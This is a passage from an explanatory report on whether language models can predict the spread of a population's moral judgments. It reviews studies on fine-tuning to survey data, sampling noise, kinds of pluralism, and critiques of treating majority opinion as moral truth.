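For the parent who would rather not pay for a brother's graduate school, one profile might stress autonomy and child welfare, and another compassion and harmony. The model could then reach opposite verdicts under the two profiles. The profiles themselves contain no verdicts, so the model still has to work out what each value implies for the case.

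Mixing the verdicts of ten models had left an average gap of 22 percentage points between people and models. Profiling reduced the gap to 8 points, which Russo and colleagues report as a 64.3 percent improvement. On the most divided dilemmas, it fell from 31 points to 5. Extra randomness alone cannot explain this, because splitting the verdicts evenly every time would have left a gap of about 25 points. The models' reasons also became more varied, with the ten most common values falling from 81.6 to 51.3 percent of all mentions.

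The level of detail in the values mattered. The gap did not shrink when the researchers drew profiles from six broad moral concerns, such as fairness and loyalty.

The 64.3 percent figure is probably too high for new cases, because the researchers took the value frequencies from comments on the same dilemmas they used for the test. On 300 other dilemmas from the same forum, the gap fell by 54.2 percent, from 24 points to 11.

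For users who see only one reply, Russo and colleagues also merged several profiles into a single explanation. In a study, 100 participants rated these explanations as more pluralistic than ordinary ones but preferred them only 51.6 percent of the time.

Profiling needs much more human data than the other methods. A researcher can ask a model for proportions without surveying anyone, but to build value profiles, someone must first collect thousands of explanations from the population being studied. Russo and colleagues had explanations from only one forum, so using their profiles to predict judgments in Nigeria or Indonesia would bring the forum users' norms into the predictions.

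## Predicting people and questions that no survey covers

Predicting a population's moral judgments would be most useful where no survey has measured them, since an official with a good recent survey hardly needs a model. But without a survey, officials can't check a model's predictions directly, and the model's stated confidence is a poor indicator of its errors.

Researchers estimate how well a model predicts such cases by hiding part of an existing survey. They train the model on some questions, groups or countries, have it predict the others, and compare its predictions with the real answers. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the hidden cases resemble the ones no survey covers.

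### Training on survey results

Researchers can train a model to match a survey by giving it a question, the possible answers and the name of a group or country. A program compares the probability the model gives each answer with the share of people in that group or country who chose it, then adjusts the model slightly to bring the two closer. It repeats this for each question.

Most of this work measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With *p* for the survey's shares and *q* for the model's probabilities, it equals

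Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

and is 0 for a perfect match. The table shows its value for a question to which 60 percent of people answer "yes" and 40 percent "no".

| Model's probability of "yes" | Total variation distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 97% | 0.37 | 0.75 |

Between the last two rows, the total variation distance rises by less than a quarter, but the divergence more than doubles. Training with the divergence therefore penalises a model heavily for almost ruling out an answer that many people give. Training on individual people's answers would ideally produce the same result in theory, but in practice it can reduce the variation in answers, as Ziaei found.

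### How close a prediction can get

Even a perfect model would not match a survey exactly, because a survey is only a sample. Suppose 60 percent of a country's adults call an act acceptable, and two pollsters each question 100 adults chosen at random. The difference between their results has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.069

The two polls will therefore differ by 5.5 percentage points on average, and about one time in 20 they will differ by 14 points or more. With 1,000 people in each poll, the average difference falls to 1.7 points. The average difference grows with the number of answer options. On a question with five equally popular answers, two polls of 100 people would have an average total variation distance of about 0.11.

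Researchers estimate this noise by repeatedly resampling a survey's respondents and measuring how much the results change. The noise is greater for small groups, so a model can seem to predict a minority's views badly only because the survey's estimate of those views is imprecise.

People also change their answers when asked again. Imagine that 10 of the 60 people who said "acceptable" switch to "unacceptable" a month later, and 10 of the other 40 switch the other way. The split is still 60–40, but a researcher who used each person's first answer to predict the second would be right only 80 percent of the time. Changes that cancel out like this limit how accurately anyone can predict individuals' answers, but not the population's split. Other changes shift the split, for instance when an earlier question in the survey puts people in a different frame of mind. Resampling the same answers can't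 detect those shifts, so it understates the uncertainty.

### New questions and new groups

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four base models on the answers of 22 American groups to 3,229 questions from Pew polls. They tested the models on about 500 other Pew questions, from polls on topics not in the training data, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. Their full dataset is called SubPOP. The table gives Wasserstein distances for the largest model, Llama 3 70B.

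| | New Pew topics | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over the options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt, no training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| After training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Sampling noise | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training removed about two fifths of the avoidable error on the Pew questions and half of it on the General Social Survey. The remaining error was about three times the sampling noise. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much training data would reduce the error of another of their models, Mistral 7B, to 0.07 on the Pew questions.

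The gains were also fairly even across groups. Before training, the distances for Llama 2 7B ranged from 0.144 for Americans with a high-school diploma or some college to 0.208 for very conservative Americans. After training, they ranged from 0.092 to 0.115, and the highest distance was for people over 65.

The training data had no separate figures for age groups, yet predictions for them improved about as much as predictions for groups in the training data. This is encouraging, but the training data already included these people's answers in the figures for other groups. For example, the answers of a 70-year-old Republican woman in the South count towards the figures for women, Republicans and Southerners. Predicting the answers of a group that the polls had missed altogether would be a harder test.

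Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models to predict each participant's answer from demographic facts, the question and the version of the experiment that the participant saw. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 American experiments. On 40 experiments left out of training, the Wasserstein distance between predicted and actual answer distributions fell from 0.205 to 0.151 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Predicting an even spread of answers would have scored 0.203, so the model was no better than that before finetuning. Sampling noise alone would have scored 0.125, so finetuning removed about two thirds of the avoidable error.

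The same training made the model slightly worse at predicting individuals, with its accuracy score falling from 72.9 to 69.5 percent. Both can happen if, for example, every group splits 60–40. A model that always predicts the majority answer is then right 60 percent of the time, while a model that gives the two answers in their true proportions matches the distribution perfectly but is right only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

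The predictions were much better for experiments that the model had partly seen. When Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on three quarters of the versions of each experiment and tested it on the rest, the distance fell as low as 0.063, below their estimate of the sampling noise (0.090). In some of the experiments the same people saw several versions, so part of the improvement may come from the model having already learned those people's answers.

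How far the training carries over to other subjects is less certain. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, found that it depends on how closely the topics are related, as politics and trust in institutions are. Trained models could also get worse at unrelated tasks and lose some creative ability. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained on political polls will predict judgments about divorce or euthanasia.

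### New countries

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven models on World Values Survey data covering 46 countries and 150 questions. For testing, they held back eight African countries, 11 countries with medium-sized economies, and about 60 questions, mostly on politics.

As a control, they also replaced the country in each prompt with a randomly chosen one after training. If a model has learned how countries differ, the wrong country should make its predictions much worse. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

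| | Before training | Trained, wrong country named | Trained, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, training questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Medium-economy countries, training questions | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Medium-economy countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

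When the prompt named the wrong country, the model kept about three quarters of its improvement on the training questions and more than 80 percent of its improvement on the new questions. It had mainly learned how people in general answer surveys, and less about how answers differ between countries such as Kenya and Sweden. Cao and colleagues also found that predictions varied less between countries than the real answers do, with or without training.

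The high scores for new countries are less impressive than they look. The models had already learned how people in 46 other countries answered the same questions, so they could do fairly well on Kenya by predicting something close to the average of those countries. They could not do this for new questions, and the four models based on Llama did clearly worse on them. The three based on Qwen showed no consistent difference.

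The study provides little evidence about moral judgment, because the researchers used the survey's 35 questions on religion and ethics to tune their method, not to test it.

### Correcting a model with a few real answers

Retraining may be unnecessary if a model's predictions are wrong in a consistent way. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) left the models unchanged and used a regression to correct the predicted shares, then rescaled them to add up to 100 percent. For example, if a model tends to predict 60 percent for answers that only about 45 percent of people give, the regression lowers such predictions.

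The tests covered 15 models and 92 questions from three surveys. The correction improved results in 95 percent of the combinations of model, survey and method. Scores for sampled answers rose most, from about 64 to 85 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Scores for stated proportions rose from about 80 to 85. The regression usually needed only one to ten examples, each of which was one group's answers to one question.

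The correction did not help every group. The next table covers questions on science and health, using stated proportions. Kambhatla and colleagues average their results over five models, but one small model, OLMo-2 7B, began with such poor predictions that including it inflates the average gain. The table therefore averages only the other four.

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
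| Central Africa | 77.6 | 81.7 |
| South America | 80.4 | 84.2 |
| North America | 88.9 | 85.4 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 88.6 | 83.5 |
| Northern Europe | 89.6 | 84.9 |

The gap between Northern Europe and Central Africa shrank from 12 points to about 3, but more than half of the reduction came from worse predictions for Northern Europe. The prompts did not name a region, so each model made one prediction for the whole world, and correcting that prediction could only move it closer to some regions and further from others. The test also had only four to six examples per group, and few of the differences were statistically significant.

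Other researchers give the model more information about the target country. *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods become less accurate when the culture or the topic changes. The paper's method looks up a country's answers to related questions in the World Values Survey. The model then estimates which values each answer option expresses and predicts the distribution of answers. This reduced the divergence from the real answers by up to 44 percent on average, compared with strong alternatives.

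In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned real respondents' answers to the cultural map's questions into short descriptions of their values. Twelve models then played those respondents and answered other questions from the same survey. In most cases, prompting with these descriptions predicted a country's average answers better than naming the country or giving demographic facts. It helped most in countries such as Ghana, where the other prompts did badly.

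The models' answers still varied too little. Raising the temperature would add variety but also pull the average towards the middle of the scale, so Abels and colleagues combined a higher temperature with a second adjustment that keeps the average unchanged.

Both methods depend on survey data from the target country, so they can extend an existing survey to new questions but can't replace a missing one.

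### How answers go together

To predict how people would answer a new question from their answers to others, a model has to learn which opinions go together. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The paper compared persona prompts with OpinionGPT, versions of the same model that other researchers had trained on Reddit posts by particular groups, such as Germans or women. For ten groups, each method produced 500 answers to each of 193 questions from the World Values Survey.

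OpinionGPT came closer to people's answers on individual questions for eight of the ten groups. Like Libovický, the researchers then compared the correlations between questions in the models' answers with those in people's answers, but they used group averages instead of individual respondents.

| | Match with the human pattern |
|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 |
| Persona prompts | 0.16 |
| Half of the survey's respondents against the other half | 0.999 |

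A model that got every group's average exactly right would also get this pattern right. But groups often differ by only a few points, so small errors on each question can put them in the wrong order. Suppose 52 percent of men and 55 percent of women accept an act, and a model predicts 54 and 53. Each prediction is off by only two points, but together they wrongly show men as more accepting than women.

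Because the models answered each question separately, this test can't show whether they know which opinions tend to be held by the same people. Suppose half of a country accepts divorce and half accepts abortion. Half the country accepts both if these are the same people, but only a quarter does if the two opinions are unrelated. A model can predict both shares perfectly without distinguishing these cases, and a government that wanted to reform both laws would need to know which is true.

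Williams and colleagues tested only one small model, which had extra training on Reddit posts instead of surveys. Their results show that good scores on single questions are not enough, but they don't show that models trained on surveys would fail in the same way.

### Opinions that change

Opinions can change after a survey ends, so even a long record of surveys doesn't show what a country's people think now. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow such changes. It used 10,360 cases in which a survey asked the same question in the same country in two different years between 1985 and 2022. Six models, including GPT-5.4, predicted the distribution of answers for each year.

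Some of the real changes in opinion were large. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70 percent in 1996 to 39 percent in 2018. But the models' predictions for different years usually stayed close together. Where opinion had changed noticeably, the predictions for both years were closer to the real answers from just one of those years in 80 to 87 percent of cases. Each prediction was closest to the answers from its own year in only 9 to 15 percent. These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers first removed the quarter of questions that each model predicted worst.

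Sampling noise may account for some of the smallest changes. Two samples of 500 people, the minimum size in this study, differ by an average of 2.5 points on a question that splits 60–40, and the researchers counted anything above 3 points as a change. But noise can't explain the main result, because the models captured the smallest share of the change where the change was largest.

The errors also varied by subject and region. When opinion had changed a lot, the models predicted the right direction 82 to 94 percent of the time on family and priorities in life, but only about half the time on democracy and social inequality. Where opinion was stable, they did about equally well in Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. Where it had changed a lot, they predicted both years accurately in 35 percent of Western cases in the World Values Survey, compared with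 an average of 16 percent in the Middle East, North Africa, and South and Southeast Asia. The regional gap was smaller in the other survey. A test based on a single year can therefore miss a skew that appears when opinions change.

Naming the year in the prompt made little difference overall. None of these models had special training on dated surveys, which might help.

### A test that would count

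These studies suggest that a convincing test would need survey results released after all of the model's training, including pretraining, has ended, to avoid contamination. The eighth wave of the World Values Survey is a good opportunity. Saha and colleagues note that its results were still unreleased when they wrote, so researchers could publish their predictions in advance.

Second, the test should leave out the group's members as well as its label. To test predictions for the elderly, a researcher should remove older respondents before calculating the training figures for women, Republicans and every other group. For countries, leaving out a whole region is a stricter test than leaving out only Kenya and training on its neighbours.

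Third, contested moral questions need their own results, because high accuracy on easy questions can hide errors on contested ones. A researcher could report separately on questions where no answer gets more than 60 percent of responses.

The results should also show the error for each group, corrected for sampling noise. On a 60–40 question, a sample of 100 people adds 0.6 × 0.4 / 100 = 0.0024 to the average squared error, or 24 in squared percentage points. If a model's root-mean-square error for such a group is 8 points, the corrected error is about √(64 − 24) = 6.3 points.

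Finally, the model has to beat what people could do without it. Three comparisons would be especially informative:

- the country's results in the previous wave, for questions that the survey has asked before
- the average of neighbouring countries that answered the same question
- the same model with the wrong country or group in the prompt

A model that fails the last comparison is predicting people in general, however accurate it looks.

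Such a test would still cover only places that pollsters can reach. Some countries have no surveys because they are at war or their governments forbid polling, and those conditions may also make people there think differently. A model's success elsewhere is therefore weak evidence that it can predict their judgments.

If cost is the only obstacle to a full survey, a small poll can check the model's prediction. With 200 randomly chosen people, the margin of error on a question that splits 60–40 is about 7 points. A poll of that size can detect a prediction that is off by 20 points, but it can't confirm that one is accurate to within a few points.

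## Whether the distribution is the right thing to predict

Even if a model could accurately state what share of any group calls an act wrong, that would still be a fact about opinion. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice, or who wants a machine to behave well, usually wants to know what is right. How much a distribution of opinions helps depends on what people do with it.

### The case for predicting the spread

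A single answer leaves out everyone who disagrees with it. An official who hears only that people in a country oppose assisted dying doesn't learn whether 5 or 45 percent support it, and may treat a question that divides the country as settled.

If a model gives only a single answer, a program that acts on it will also treat a 52–48 split like a 97–3 one. If the program had the predicted share of people who would give each answer, it could stop and consult someone when the split is close.

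*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) adds that training a model towards the average preference treats people's differences as noise, although those differences are information about what people want. It also warns that unfairness grows when many decision makers rely on the same system.

Variety in a model's answers is not good in itself. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that where people strongly agree, a faithful model's answers should be concentrated too.

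### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three things a model might do about disagreement.

- **Overton pluralism** means giving all the reasonable answers to a question, usually in one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a chosen point of view, such as a religion, a school of thought or a nationality.
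- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a particular population gives it.

When people in a hypothetical country are asked who should be allowed a doctor's help to die, 50 percent say terminally ill adults, 20 percent say anyone whose suffering is unbearable, and 30 percent say nobody.

| | The model's answer | The test |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | One reply that sets out all three positions and the main reasons for each | Does it include every reasonable position? |
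| Steerable, with a request for the Catholic view | Nobody, because no one may deliberately end an innocent life, though a patient may refuse burdensome treatment | Does it represent Catholic teaching correctly? |
| Distributional | In 100 separate replies, about 50 say the terminally ill, 20 say anyone with unbearable suffering and 30 say nobody | Do the shares match the country's? |

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A model that sets out all three positions every time has Overton pluralism, but it never answers as any actual citizen would. According to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, post-training shifts models toward roughly this behavior.

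Sorensen and colleagues measured how post-training changed the match between models' and Americans' answers to multiple-choice questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, where 0 is a perfect match. Post-training raised the distance from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma. Because a multiple-choice answer cannot present several views, the test could not detect any gain in Overton pluralism.

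Testing any kind of pluralism also requires a definite group of people to compare the model with. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that specified both an aim and a group. They recorded 18 tests of distributional pluralism, 16 of steerable pluralism and only four of Overton pluralism, counting a study more than once if it had several aims or groups. None of the four Overton tests compared countries or social groups, so there is little evidence on whether models cover the range of views that, say, Nigerians consider reasonable.

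Overton pluralism also requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it, and they allow developers to add restrictions, such as for safety. By that standard, a common prejudice is reasonable unless a developer excludes it. They count an answer as correct if an overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. That may be a sensible working rule, but it assumes that near-universal agreement settles a moral question.

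### What people believe and what is right

Delphi's developers called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning a record of what people judge to be right or wrong. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) rejected that description in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. When Delphi outputs "it's wrong", the user gets a verdict on the act, not a report of what American crowd workers think. Talat and colleagues conclude that any program that generates moral judgments is normative, in that it tells people what they ought to do, whatever its developers intended.

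This objection is strong against a model that gives moral verdicts and weaker against one that reports what share of people hold a view. "Sixty-two percent of Americans call this wrong" is a factual claim that a survey could refute. But a developer who programs a machine to avoid whatever most people condemn turns that number into a moral rule.

Talat and colleagues also object to averaging. They recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess came very close to the true weight. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because no instrument can check a moral judgment as scales can check a guess about weight. Their main example is prejudice against Roma people, which most people hold in some parts of Europe. A model trained on the judgments of people there could learn the prejudice. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Word on Machine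 Ethics* (2021), they wrote that the average moral judgment "is not inherently correct".

Predicting a distribution meets only part of this objection. In a country where most people accept slavery, a model that predicts the majority view omits the abolitionists' view. A model that predicts the distribution would show that abolitionists exist, but not that they are right. The distribution also depends on whom the pollsters ask. A survey of American voters in 1850 would have left out enslaved people.

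Moral views change partly because people argue about them, and Talat and colleagues think automated judgments hinder that process. They call a moral standard built from existing opinions "populism without democracy", because it appeals to the majority without letting anyone take part or object. Responsibility also becomes unclear, because a model combines thousands of judgments into a view that nobody in particular holds, whereas a crowd worker can be asked to defend their own judgment. Some laws, including the European Union's data protection regulation, let people challenge automated decisions that affect their rights, but a moral prediction hidden inside a larger system is hard to challenge.

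A defender of prediction can reply that every available standard comes from fallible people living at a particular time. Developers who ignore public opinion will probably follow their own, which may be no wiser and is less representative. This is a fair reply to the complaint that majorities make mistakes, but it doesn't answer the complaint about debate, because developers who write down their standard at least give the public something to argue with.

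### Answers at random

A model that applies distributional pluralism literally gives bad advice. If 70 percent of people call an act wrong and 30 percent call it acceptable, a model that answers in those proportions will give two people who ask the same question opposite answers 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Neither person learns the reasons for either view, or even that people disagree.

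Such a model also repeats harmful views as often as people hold them, a limitation that Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. In the World Values Survey, 91 percent of New Zealanders say that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23 percent of people in Tajikistan. A model that matched New Zealanders perfectly could therefore fail to condemn wife-beating in about one reply out of 11, while one that matched people in Tajikistan would fail in about three out of four.

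Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model's answers to a range of reasonable ones. That would make the model safer to talk to, but its answers would no longer match the population's. For most purposes, it is simpler to have the model state what share of people give each answer instead of sampling one. Reporting that 23 percent of people in Tajikistan reject wife-beating outright doesn't endorse any view, and everyone who asks gets the same reply.

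### Human rights as a standard

If prejudice is part of public opinion, making models less Western could make some of their answers worse. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested this by giving five models the questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. They measured how closely each model's answers resembled those of WEIRD countries. Then they had three models judge whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional documents, from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab states and Africa. They counted an answer as a violation if at least two of the three models judged it to be one.

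In the table, "Western lean" is a rank correlation that is higher when a model's answers are closer to those of Western countries than to those of other countries. The other columns give the share of answers counted as violations.

| | Western lean | Universal Declaration | ASEAN | Arab | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
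| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues report that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were "2% to 4%" more likely to violate human rights. Those figures fit a comparison with GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration, in percentage points. Compared with GPT-3.5, which had the strongest Western lean, the differences are only 1.7 points for BLOOM and 0.1 for Qwen. Under all three regional documents, BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5. (The ASEAN figure for GPT-3.5 may be a misprint, since the paper names Llama 3 as the worst model there.)

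Five models are also too few to establish a trend. Under the Universal Declaration, models with a stronger Western lean generally had fewer violations, and eight of the ten pairs of models fit this pattern. A random ranking would fit at least this well about one time in nine. GPT-4 may also have done best because it was the most capable model or had the most safety training, not because of its Western lean.

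The scoring adds more uncertainty. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand, with an expert settling their disagreements, and found that the judges had scored 91 percent of the answers correctly. But if about 14 percent of answers are violations, a judge that never found any would be right 86 percent of the time. Based on the published percentages, there were probably about 350 answers per model, so GPT-4 and BLOOM differ by about 13 answers, while a 9 percent error rate would affect about 31 answers for each model. The errors would cancel out in the comparison if the judges made the same mistakes for every model, but nobody has shown that they did.

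Some of the answers counted as violations are descriptions rather than moral judgments. One survey question asks how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the country's elections. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "Fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of the right to take part in government, even though the answer describes an abuse without approving of it.

GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM served as judges and were also among the models being judged. GPT-4 came out best, but Qwen and BLOOM did not, so there is no clear sign that the judges favoured their own answers.

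The examples of sexist answers don't separate Western from non-Western models either. GPT-3.5 and BLOOM both agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is, and GPT-3.5 also agreed that avoiding pregnancy is a woman's responsibility. The survey's own figures on wife-beating are much better evidence that faithful prediction can conflict with human rights, because they come from people and differ enormously between countries.

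A further objection to the comparison is that rights documents express a moral view of their own. The United Nations had only 58 members when it adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. The African Charter puts more weight on collective rights, and the ASEAN and Arab documents put more on state sovereignty and local values. Scoring a model's answers against any of these documents shows how far the answers depart from that document's values, which a critic may not share.

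But a rights document still differs from an opinion poll. Its principles are stated openly, so people can argue about them and change them, as Talat and colleagues want. Rights documents also exist partly to protect people from majorities, so they would be of little use if they never conflicted with public opinion. Zhou and colleagues also found that the four documents are similar in most of their articles, which makes it harder to dismiss the principles as purely Western.

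A developer who accepts those principles should still keep them separate from the forecast. A prediction that nearly everyone in Tajikistan rejects wife-beating would be more comfortable than the survey result, but it would be wrong.

### What a majority is evidence of

A distribution of opinion might help people find out what is right. If 70 percent of people call an act wrong, that seems to be some reason to think it is wrong. But the chance that it is wrong need not be 70 percent, because that depends on how reliable people are and whether they formed their opinions independently.

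The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the simplest case in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group choosing by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct, and it rests on two conditions.

- **Competence:** each person is more likely than not to be right, and all are equally likely.
- **Independence:** whether one person is right tells you nothing about whether another is.

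If both conditions hold, the chance that the majority is right rises toward 100 percent as the group grows. When each person is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 65 percent of the time in a group of three and 98 percent of the time in a group of 101.

The same reasoning can run backwards, from a vote to the truth. Suppose 100 people judge an act, 70 call it wrong and 30 don't, and before the vote either answer was equally likely to be correct. If each person is right with probability *p*, the odds that the act is wrong are

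(*p* / (1 − *p*))⁷⁰⁻³⁰

to one. With *p* = 0.51, that is (0.51 / 0.49)⁴⁰, or about 5 to 1, which is a probability of 83 percent.

| Chance that each person is right | Chance that the act is wrong |
|---|---|
| 40% | less than 0.01% |
| 49% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 83% |
| 60% | more than 99.99% |

The same vote can therefore be strong evidence for either answer, or no evidence at all. It makes the majority's answer 70 percent likely to be right only if each person is right about 50.5 percent of the time. We also can't tell from the vote alone whether people are competent. In a very large group of independent people, a 70–30 split would suggest that each person is right either 70 percent or 30 percent of the time, but we couldn't tell which.

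For moral questions, independence is the harder condition to meet. People who have never met and who vote in secret can still make the same mistakes for the same reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists shared evidence, language and concepts among the common causes that make people's errors correlate, and a shared culture supplies all three.

In the extreme case, suppose the 70 people who condemn the act grew up in one religion, the 30 who accept it grew up in another, and everyone simply repeats what their religion teaches. That leaves only two independent judgments, one on each side. If the two religions are equally reliable, the chance that the act is wrong is 50 percent. Real people think for themselves to some extent, so the true figure is between this and the figures in the table.

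One can try to restore independence by taking the shared influences as given and looking at how people judge under them. But some of those influences will be misleading, and under these the average person is more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence condition fails. In their encyclopedia entry, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann call this the fundamental tension between the two conditions. Their own version of the theorem allows for it but reaches a weaker conclusion. If a society's upbringing leads people towards the right answer on 80 percent of moral questions and away from it on the other 20 percent, even a majority of millions will be right only 80 percent of the time.

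Agreement between societies with little shared history is therefore better evidence than agreement within one society. A language model is a poor place to look for such agreement. If one model predicts that people in 40 countries condemn an act, all 40 predictions come from the same training. GPT-4o mini's answers were also more alike across Western and non-Western countries than people's are. Asking a model the same question 1,000 times doesn't help, because it adds no new people.

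The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer for people to find. Many philosophers doubt this for moral questions, and Talat and colleagues would deny that finding one is like weighing an ox. But the encyclopedia explains that the correct answer can be a standard that a society has constructed, as long as it exists before the vote. It need not exist independently of all human minds. Those who reject even this kind of correct answer can still care about the distribution, because people may deserve a say in a decision whether or not it has a correct answer.

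Ambiguous questions cause a more practical problem. A person who thinks assisted dying is wrong may also think the law should permit it. If some respondents answer the moral question and others the legal one, the distribution of their answers doesn't measure opinion on either question.

Disagreement about a moral question is a stronger reason for doubt than agreement is for confidence. If a model correctly predicts a 52–48 split, nobody should treat the question as obvious, since at least 48 percent of people are wrong if there is a correct answer. If it correctly predicts a 97–3 split, people may have found the answer, or they may have grown up with the same prejudice.

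### Research, advice and an AI's conduct

Separating these uses resolves much of the dispute. Social researchers want to know what people think, so they need a distribution. Any prejudice in it is a finding, and filtering out unreasonable answers would distort the result. Voters may want the same kind of information. Jo gives the example of a Californian who wants to know how the rest of the state is likely to vote on a ballot measure.

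Talat and colleagues grant that judgments collected from people might help to describe a population's ethics. They could accept this use, but they want researchers to justify any new method by comparing it with existing ones, such as surveys and behavioural experiments. Supporters of distributional prediction already measure their success against surveys, so they have no reason to refuse, and the remaining dispute is about accuracy.

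Advice is different because the person asking has to decide something. Suppose a woman's dying father has asked her to help him end his life. She needs to know the considerations on each side, the law and perhaps what her religion teaches. Sorensen and colleagues recommend Overton pluralism for advice, partly because chatbots now give confident but inconsistent answers that influence what users think. A steerable model could then explain her religion's view if she asked. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to cover several views, whereas an earlier system needed a group of models and another model to merge their replies.

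It is harder to say whether the adviser should also mention what share of people hold each view. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that stating how much support each view has could prevent false balance, in which a fringe opinion gets as much room as a common one. This works well when the user wants to know how common a view is, but badly when a gay teenager asks whether he is doing something wrong in a country where 80 percent of people would say yes. He would learn what to expect from his neighbours, but the figure doesn't answer his question, and he may think it does.

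A supporter of predicting distributions could agree to leave out the share of people who hold each view unless it bears on the decision. Talat and colleagues would probably object less to such advice than to Delphi's verdicts, since they would prefer models to assist people who make their own decisions. They would still want users to be able to see and dispute the reasons.

The two sides still disagree most about how to judge an AI's conduct. Barnett's proposal needs a function that evaluates whether an outcome is good, but a distribution gives only the share of people who think it is. An AI that has to act can't do both what 70 percent of people want and what the other 30 percent want. Sorensen and colleagues themselves say that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

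Talat and colleagues call programs that automate moral judgment "unsafe at any accuracy", so more accurate predictions would not satisfy them. They compare safe machines to seat belts, which protect people without any grasp of ethics. The comparison works for a program with a narrow task, but less well for an AI agent that handles a company's correspondence. Such an agent needs some general standard, because nobody can foresee every situation in which it might lie or cause harm.

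People could instead write that standard down. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes research that treats choosing values for AI as a governance problem that requires legitimate input from the people affected. In one example, Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public deliberate on the principles a model should follow. Zhou and colleagues suggest building human rights principles into models in a similar way, though they expect this to resolve only part of the conflict with cultural representation.

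Predicted distributions could still have a limited place alongside written principles. An AI could stop and ask a responsible person whenever a model predicts that people would be divided about what it is about to do. This would give supporters of distributions a practical use for predicted disagreement while keeping a person who can hear objections and answer for the decision, as critics want. It would require better forecasts of disagreement than even GPT-5 gave.

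A predicted consensus does not justify going ahead, because a society can be nearly unanimous in mistreating a minority. An AI that stops to ask only when it predicts a split would not stop in those cases, and only a limit that people had set in advance, such as a rule against discrimination, would prevent the harm.

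## From a distribution to a decision

Suppose a model correctly predicts that 60 percent of people will call an online comment toxic, 30 percent will call it acceptable and 10 percent will be unsure. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) ask in *Jury Learning* how a developer should act on such a prediction. If the aim is to satisfy as many people as possible, the developer should label the comment toxic. But someone has to choose that aim, and decide whose answers count and how to combine them.

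### Whose answers count

An AI company must decide whether its model may help with an act that three countries see differently.

| | Population | Accept the act | Number who accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1,000 million | 20% | 200 million |
| Country B | 100 million | 70% | 70 million |
| Country C | 10 million | 90% | 9 million |

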